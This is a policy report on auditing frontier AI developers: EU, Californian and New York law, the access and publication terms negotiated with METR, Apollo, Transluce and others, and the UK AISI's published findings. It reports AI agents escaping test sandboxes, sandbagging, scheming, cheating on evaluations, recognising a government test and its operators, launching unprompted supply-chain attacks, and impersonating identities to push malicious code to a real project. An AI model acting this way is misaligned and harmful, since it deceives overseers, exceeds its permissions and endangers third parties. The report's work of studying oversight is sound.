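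Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the four duties that CSET lists from the Act are to evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure, and none of them mentions outsiders. If a developer that had not signed the Code relied on its own staff's tests, the Commission would have to argue that the general duty to evaluate implies an outside evaluator.

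Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also disclose how much it involved outside evaluators. California does not require developers to hire any, but a large developer that used none must disclose that.

Two other Californian bills dealt with auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme's rigour would depend heavily on how strictly the state approved certifiers. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. A register would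 help outsiders see who is auditing, but it would not change who selects or pays the auditor.

Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory, so a developer could not avoid bad news by never hiring an auditor. This would not by itself make auditors independent, because a company required to have an audit may still choose the auditor, as companies do with their accountants.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. It promises an outside auditor but does not specify how the auditor would carry out a review, and nobody can enforce it. A company could probably give its auditor only two days and a slide presentation without breaking any of the accord's terms. The administration also has not published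 the framework for its separate voluntary testing scheme.

### What must come out, and what may stay in

The Act's confidentiality rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. Officials may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but it may prevent a later investigator from rechecking what an earlier one saw. The rule still allows the authorities to issue warnings.

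When the European Commission gathers information in proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a developer justify each trade secret claim, supply a version with the secrets removed and briefly describe each removal. If the developer does not respond, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It can also release a genuine trade secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the developer a week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission can issue a decision explaining its reasons and publish after at least another week. A private evaluator bound by a contract like the one Reuters saw cannot override a developer's objection in this way.

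The Commission has no duty to publish what its tests find. Nothing in the access rules, the fining rules or Article 92 requires even a short report on a model it has evaluated. American drug law, by comparison, requires the regulator to publish its reviews of the new drugs it approves. Under Article 101, the Commission must give the board of member states information about fines, as appropriate. If a developer faces a fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, provided they keep it to themselves. This access protects the developer's right to defend itself and shows that very sensitive material can be disclosed under controls.

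A developer that signs the Code agrees to write and publish summaries of its safety framework and of its report on each model, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The fuller documents go to the AI Office, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* confirms that Article 78 applies to them. To know whether a summary is fair, the public has to rely on the AI Office to compare it with the full document.

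SB 53 is stricter about redactions in one respect. A developer may cut passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for the cut allows, and it must keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

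California's public records law exempts the incident reports and quarterly summaries about internal use that developers send to the state, so journalists cannot obtain them by asking. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. This could reveal how many incidents developers reported and of what kinds, which outsiders cannot now count, but it will not name the companies involved. Because there are so few large developers, officials may also have to be vague to avoid identifying a company.

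New York's law has a similar division. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess the developers and issue annual reports. Those reports could become a useful independent account, but nobody will know how detailed they are until the first one appears.

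### Powers on paper and in use

The laws set out who may demand what, and the possible penalties for refusal. How often officials make demands and how honestly developers respond can be learned only from seeing the laws in use, and the European powers are just four months old.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some questions concerned independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received the requests. In November Virkkunen said that the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

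By then the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Developers must report such incidents, and Virkkunen told ECO that they had done so. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Fines cannot make companies report incidents they have not noticed. This episode is the best evidence so far on how the reporting duty works, and it is not encouraging, although a regulator that did not ask would not have discovered the gaps.

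According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the follow-up questions also covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power. They also urge the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They favour strict enforcement, but Virkkunen's account supports their complaint that officials know mainly what companies report.

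Testing models directly takes equipment and people. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that cites the technology publisher Heise. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office needed many more skilled staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and suggested the British institute as a model for recruitment. The Commission now has the legal power that the British testers have lacked, but it may not have enough testers of its own.

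Confidentiality also makes the Commission's use of these powers hard to judge, because it could evaluate a model without disclosing the result.

### Which findings would reach the public

Most of the information these laws make public comes from developers. Under SB 53, readers get a company's safety framework, its account of the risk assessments for each new model, and a description of how far outsiders were involved. Under the Code, they get summaries, from which developers can omit more. New York's law will add published safety protocols. Readers can compare these documents with a developer's later conduct, and California's attorney general can sue over false ones.

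Evidence that might contradict the developer mostly goes to officials. The Commission can examine a model in depth without publishing anything. California's officials receive incident reports and summaries about internal use, but the public gets only anonymised totals of the incidents. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires an examiner independent of the developer to publish findings about a named model.

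The annual reports from New York's new office may come closer to doing so, and Illinois's audits could too if the auditors' conclusions become public. In the summary of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Obernolte's office, the duty to undergo audits is separate from the duty to publish, and a compulsory audit's report can stay private. Under the White House accord, a company could send its auditor's report only to its own directors.

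## What auditors are allowed to see and publish

Private auditors have none of the European Commission's powers. They work under a contract with the developer that determines what they see and how much of it they can disclose. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues complained that these contracts were one-off deals whose terms the public rarely saw. Several of these terms have since become public because some evaluators now publish their conditions and Reuters reported on the bargaining.

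### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

The most basic access, called black-box access, lets an auditor send questions to a model and read its replies. One clear demonstration can show that a model is dangerous, but this kind of testing is much worse at showing that a model is safe, because nobody can try every question and a more skilful tester might have got a different answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box access has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

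An auditor who can also read the model's chain of thought learns more from a failure. If a model fails a hacking task, the auditor may not be able to tell from its answer whether it lacked the skill, refused to help, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers with this access identified sandbagging and scheming that they might otherwise have missed. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing, which auditors can't assume.

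Some testers get a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers any request, however harmful, so they can see what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. OpenAI gave such a version to a panel of biology experts, who tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Fine-tuning goes further by letting the auditor train the model on examples they choose. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss and gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do, but it is expensive. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, it did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the method, saying that few of them had the infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for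 rejecting some recommendations. The review was a real check on the company's reasoning, but the reviewers still had to trust OpenAI to run the experiment properly.

An auditor with white-box access can read and alter the numbers inside a model as it runs, and can check them for signs of deception that don't appear in its output. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed commercial model.

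To learn what a company's staff did, an auditor needs documents and interviews. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic shared existing internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. A developer can also offer an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation reveals very little, but it puts the company on record, which would embarrass the company if contrary results leaked.

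All of these depend on how much time auditors get. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Extra documents are of little use in a visit that short because evaluators don't have time to read them. Longer tests also burden developers, who have to supervise the visitors and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the auditor describes a version nobody will use.

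Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels. The first two assume at least 20 business days and the third assumes more.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries, read the chain of thought, use versions without safeguards and copies saved during training | Topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards, brief assertions about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
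| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also how the developer ran its internal tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also read and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

They read the Code's vague requirement of "appropriate" access as meaning at least the first level, and they think developers could easily offer the second today. The Commission may read the requirement differently. They also based their account of current practice on public documents, so a developer may have given someone more access than those documents show.

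More access isn't always what an auditor needs most. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this with a small neural network, which they call a probe, standing in for the auditor. They varied how many of a model's internal layers the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and measured its performance on three tasks.

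In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, across 1,650 small models. The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access to the model's internals. The second task used 1,500 small models and a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and there access to internals was decisive. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to some internals was crucial, but access to more layers added little. On kinds of lies the probe had not been trained on, more access sometimes didn't help, while a larger probe still did.

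So a developer that wants to protect its model's internals could sometimes make up for withholding them by giving an auditor more queries and computing power. This did not work in the second task, which matters most to a member of the public who doubts the developer's honesty. The experiment is limited because most of its models were tiny, the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and they did not test the value of documents or interviews.

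Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels according to how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the lowest level and in their view the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more private evidence, relies less on the company's claims and examines the company as a whole. For now, a clean audit usually means that one system looked acceptable on the evidence its developer chose to share.

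### From private pilots to public pledges

METR's early work fell short even of that. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR recalled an earlier warning that nobody could reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities until testers had examined the final version and done their own fine-tuning. It described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and computing credits.

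By November 2025 OpenAI routinely had outsiders test its models, but it kept final say over what the testers could publish. It released excerpts from its contracts, one of which requires evaluators to submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The excerpts treat unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work and even the contract terms as confidential. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on publicly released versions. Two years is long enough in this field that most readers would have lost interest in the model.

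OpenAI said that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and to its credit it named several that were published after review, including METR's on GPT-5. But outsiders can't know whether it rejected others, because an evaluator who announced a rejection would probably breach the contract. Readers therefore have some reason to be suspicious when no report appears.

Auditors given deeper access may still face limits on what they can publish. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive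 information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redacted information independently. They said they expected more openness next time.

In September the companies promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Under OpenAI's version, assessors would control their findings but developers could protect sensitive information, which leaves open who decides what is sensitive.

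Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The negotiations did not go as the pledges suggested. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in some of the talks. Each company disputed part of the account.

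Anthropic's reply confirmed some of it, however. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. Amodei's pledge included no such condition for new evaluators, at least as Reuters quoted it. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This is much looser than the 2025 contract excerpts, and it also differs from what METR and Redwood had agreed to that summer.

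METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying the same questions.

### Why developers want control

Developers have serious reasons to be careful, because an evaluator can learn trade secrets without stealing a file. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its size and design. Evaluators also tend to work for several developers and may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

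To prevent this, the companies discussed having employees watch the visiting evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The first measure would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. The second would be hard to staff in a field with so few experts. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need separate teams, and if the rule covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods, but because auditors who expect to join a developer may go easy on it.

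Security is an even stronger reason to limit what auditors see and publish. A helpful-only model would be very useful to a criminal, and others could use a full account of how testers beat a safeguard to do the same. Auditors can also be hacked. METR has disclosed two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small non-profit that held the secrets of several developers would be an attractive target for a rival company or a foreign government.

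Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and testing on the developer's own premises. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Such rules protect the evidence without restricting the auditor's conclusions.

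Deciding what to publish is hard when the evidence itself is secret. An auditor can say that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack without revealing much, but to convince a sceptical reader they would have to explain how it fails. The developer could then object that the explanation would help attackers, whether or not that was its real reason. This is why it matters so much whether the auditor can disclose and dispute redactions.

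### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October. Reuters describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those at the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

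METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR saying its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work.

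Reuters reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, instead says that Anthropic may remove these categories from METR's reports. The difference matters because an auditor that has seen something can take it into account in its conclusions, even if it cannot mention it. Legal privilege could be the largest of the three exclusions, since companies often bring in lawyers as soon as something goes badly wrong.

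These terms come close to what Amodei promised. The heavy redactions in METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic give an idea of how much a developer can still remove. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. That comparison somewhat flatters Anthropic, because a bank cannot turn its inspectors away, while Anthropic chose METR and the published terms do not oblige it to keep METR.

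A critic would naturally worry more about the first level than the third, and that concern has some merit.

SecureBio is at that level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards. A new evaluator that hopes for promotion therefore has to get its early reports past the company that will decide on the promotion. In Tirole's terms, the promotion is a favour the inspected party can grant or withhold. Anthropic could fairly answer that it has to begin with limited trust in any new evaluator.

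OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge. The best evidence on that point comes from the evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

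Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. That is longer than the usual 20 business days, although it includes Christmas. Transluce can read raw chains of thought and will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It controls its own report but cannot publish any results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

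The ban on publishing findings about internal-only models is a serious gap, because the public will learn nothing directly from Transluce's work on them, however thorough. But Transluce will report every request it made for more access and whether OpenAI agreed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer visit, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers will then have to take that conclusion on trust.

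Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone. The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

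The rule about who may talk is harder to defend. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR had good reason to ask for private interviews, since an employee with something damaging to report is unlikely to speak if OpenAI must be involved first. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October makes that even less likely.

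METR's own assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR has much wider access at Anthropic, so if it reports more problems there than at OpenAI, that might only mean that it could look in more places.

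Goodfire will instead analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent audit.

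### Who pays the auditors

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models, or both, and says that this compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it. The promise is useful, but it doesn't address the more likely problem that an auditor may want to be hired again.

Anthropic pays Accenture for the work of Faculty's evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In its October post, Anthropic went further, saying that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees can hardly matter much to it. By Mathis and colleagues' reasoning about reputation, that may make it safer than a small specialist firm with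 two or three developers as clients, though its deal to promote Anthropic's products counts against it.

Like METR, Transluce is taking no fee for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and workspace. Long tests on the most capable models use a great deal of computing. If Goyal and colleagues are right that computing power and queries can sometimes substitute for access, a developer that supplies the computing also has some control over how deep the audit goes.

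Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. With pooled funding, no single developer could punish an auditor by cutting its fee, but a developer could still refuse an auditor access unless the law or the terms of the fund required it to grant access.

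## What the UK institute has published

A government institute might be expected to publish more freely than a private auditor because it does not depend on the companies it examines for its next contract. The UK government made this case when it set up AISI in November 2023, promising "publicly accountable evaluations" that would be "independent of commercial pressures". In the three years since, AISI has named models, reported behaviour that their developers would probably not want publicised, and disclosed a serious failure in its own testing. It has also lost access to important models for reasons outside its control, and outsiders still cannot tell how much it has found but not published.

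### Openness "as appropriate"

The government qualified almost every promise of openness in the founding paper. AISI would "appropriately" share its findings with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public. It hoped that developers would let it run "unhindered" tests and share the results "as appropriate". The paper does not define "appropriate" or name anyone who would decide what qualified.

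AISI explained its policy a little further in February 2024, and Buckley (2024) summarised it for the trade association techUK in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*. AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would publish selected results but leave out anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It would choose which models to test according to how much harm it thought they could do.

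AISI has good reasons for secrecy, which stops developers from preparing their models for the tests and avoids publishing details that might help someone use a dangerous ability. But readers who see only selected results cannot repeat the tests or find out how AISI chose which results to publish. AISI's refusal to certify any model as safe helps readers by making it harder for developers to advertise a pass. AISI also sells nothing, so it lacks the commercial reason that Lizzeri's certifier had for issuing vague certificates.

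### Part of the government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But since September 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries, has answered press questions about AISI, and the two jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Whichever ministry now houses it, AISI is part of central government and its directors answer to ministers.

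Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give AISI the power to require access. For now it works through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These agreements presumably determine what AISI may publish about an unreleased model, much as contracts do for private auditors.

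Outsiders do have one tool against AISI that they lack against a private auditor. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a government department for information it holds, and the department must release it unless an exemption applies. Several exemptions fit AISI's files closely:

- Section 41 covers information that someone else gave the government in confidence, if they could sue over its release.
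- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests.
- Section 24 covers national security.
- Section 23 covers information from the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, the parent of the National Cyber Security Centre.
- Section 35 covers the making of government policy.

For sections 24, 35 and 43, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Sections 23 and 41 are absolute exemptions, although a court can consider the public interest when it decides whether a release would breach a confidence. A requester therefore probably couldn't obtain a developer's internal test log. AISI's own conclusions are somewhat easier to obtain, because section 41 applies only to information obtained from someone else. To withhold them, officials would have to rely mostly on exemptions that require a public interest test, and the requester could complain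 to the Information Commissioner about a refusal.

### From unnamed models to named ones

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested leading models on hacking, chemistry and biology, and their ability to act as agents, as well as how well their safeguards worked. It did not name the models, so readers could learn roughly how capable leading models were, but not which developers had weak safeguards.

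By November 2024 AISI was naming the models it tested. That month, it and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. A year later AISI reported on how three Claude models behaved in tests for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their operators' wishes. One was a snapshot of a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

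The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 again pooled findings, using two years of evaluations to show the general direction of AI development. Pooling lets AISI use results that it might not be free to publish individually, and a trend across many models is harder to dismiss than a single test. But the report is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular company's model.

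AISI published its most detailed results about single models in 2026. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was later the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. These results are much more useful than a general warning because AISI specified which model it tested, on what and how often it succeeded. But ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

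Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for AISI at the time, quickly cited the finding in an open letter to business leaders. She quoted AISI's judgement that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", as Computer Weekly reported in *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. In this case the government wanted the public to hear bad news about an American company's product because it wanted businesses to improve their defences.

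AISI has also published reasons to be careful with its own results. Several of them appear in the list of posts on the AI Security Institute's blog:

- Testers usually limit how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI showed that raising the limit changes how capable a model looks. A model that fails a task may simply have run out of budget.
- An open-source agent that AISI confined to a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.
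- In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

The confined agent's success is the most troubling of these for anyone who takes AISI's silence as reassurance, because a model that recognises a government test may behave better during it.

On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. A company about to sell a product would probably not have published this. AISI had tested Astra before its release but published the finding 25 days after OpenAI began rolling the model out, so the first customers did not have it when they decided whether to use Astra.

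Up to late October 2026, the headlines and summaries on AISI's blog named several OpenAI and Anthropic models and three Chinese ones (Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro), but none from Google, Meta or xAI. Yet the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament in July that AISI receives Google DeepMind's main models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The full reports may well cover Google's models in comparisons, but an outsider cannot tell whether the headlines and summaries omit them because AISI found nothing remarkable, chose to spend its time elsewhere, or agreed not to publish.

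Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing the department's annual report. That is good evidence of skill, and AISI has good reason not to describe a weakness until the developer has fixed it. But the public cannot learn from a total which companies' models had the weaknesses, or whether the companies fixed them.

### An incident in AISI's own tests

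The strongest evidence that AISI will publish embarrassing findings is what it disclosed about its own testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 tests of hacking ability in which the agents could reach the internet. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, creating false identities and trying to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

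AISI disclosed all this within ten days of the tests. It also disclosed that it had allowed the internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the most the models could do. eWEEK notes that this makes the results hard to apply to ordinary customers. The rate of about 8% of runs is specific to those conditions, and the split between the two models does not show that Mythos 5 was more dangerous, because that comparison depends on how many runs each model had. The rate is also not directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, because AISI counted a much wider range of behaviour. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

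AISI and its minister, Narayan, described the episode differently. AISI wrote that some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". Narayan said that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly", and he presented the incident as proof that Britain needs such an institute. Both accounts may be accurate, but only AISI's would make a reader ask how agents were able to keep going for a while in a government laboratory. Readers can compare the two because AISI published its own report.

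Part of the incident might have come out anyway, because the agents had contacted real people outside government who could have spoken up. But AISI disclosed much more than those people could have known. It gave the number of runs and the models involved. In October it published an update on its security, including the work still to do, and then an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

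### Who can stop a report

The founding paper does not specify whether developers or ministers have a right to edit or block AISI's reports. The 2024 policy of withholding proprietary information suggests that developers have some say, since they know what is proprietary. Ministers have authority over AISI because it is part of their department. A minister can stop a report with a conversation, whereas a private auditor has a contract that might become public, as part of OpenAI's did.

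AISI has a good record of publishing findings unwelcome to developers. The Astra and Mythos 5 reports each named a company and described its model doing something alarming, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated method of breaking the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. There is much less evidence that it publishes findings unwelcome to its own government. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of its blog posts up to late October reports a finding that plainly contradicts government policy. That might be because AISI tests companies' models and rarely has reason to judge ministers, but its independence from them remains largely untested.

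One letter shows how the decision to publish can work. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. The next day Burnham read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. In the passages quoted in Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that they saw no reliable evidence that present safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems, and said signs of AI improving itself might appear only once the process had begun.

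According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to. The letter appeared that afternoon on the government's website and on AISI's own (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). It counts in favour of AISI's directors that they put an alarming judgement in writing to a Prime Minister. But Burnham was about to make AI safety the main theme of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and the letter helped his case, so its publication does not show what would happen to a letter he wanted kept private. Outsiders also have to take the letter's judgement largely on the directors' authority, whereas with the Mythos Preview result they can at least see what AISI counted.

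### The model AISI did not get

Access had become uncertain well before Anthropic's refusal in September. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, under export restrictions imposed after it found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 by late July, but in August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what Britain would risk if it lost access to the newest models. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, published by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, relays these details from the Financial Times.

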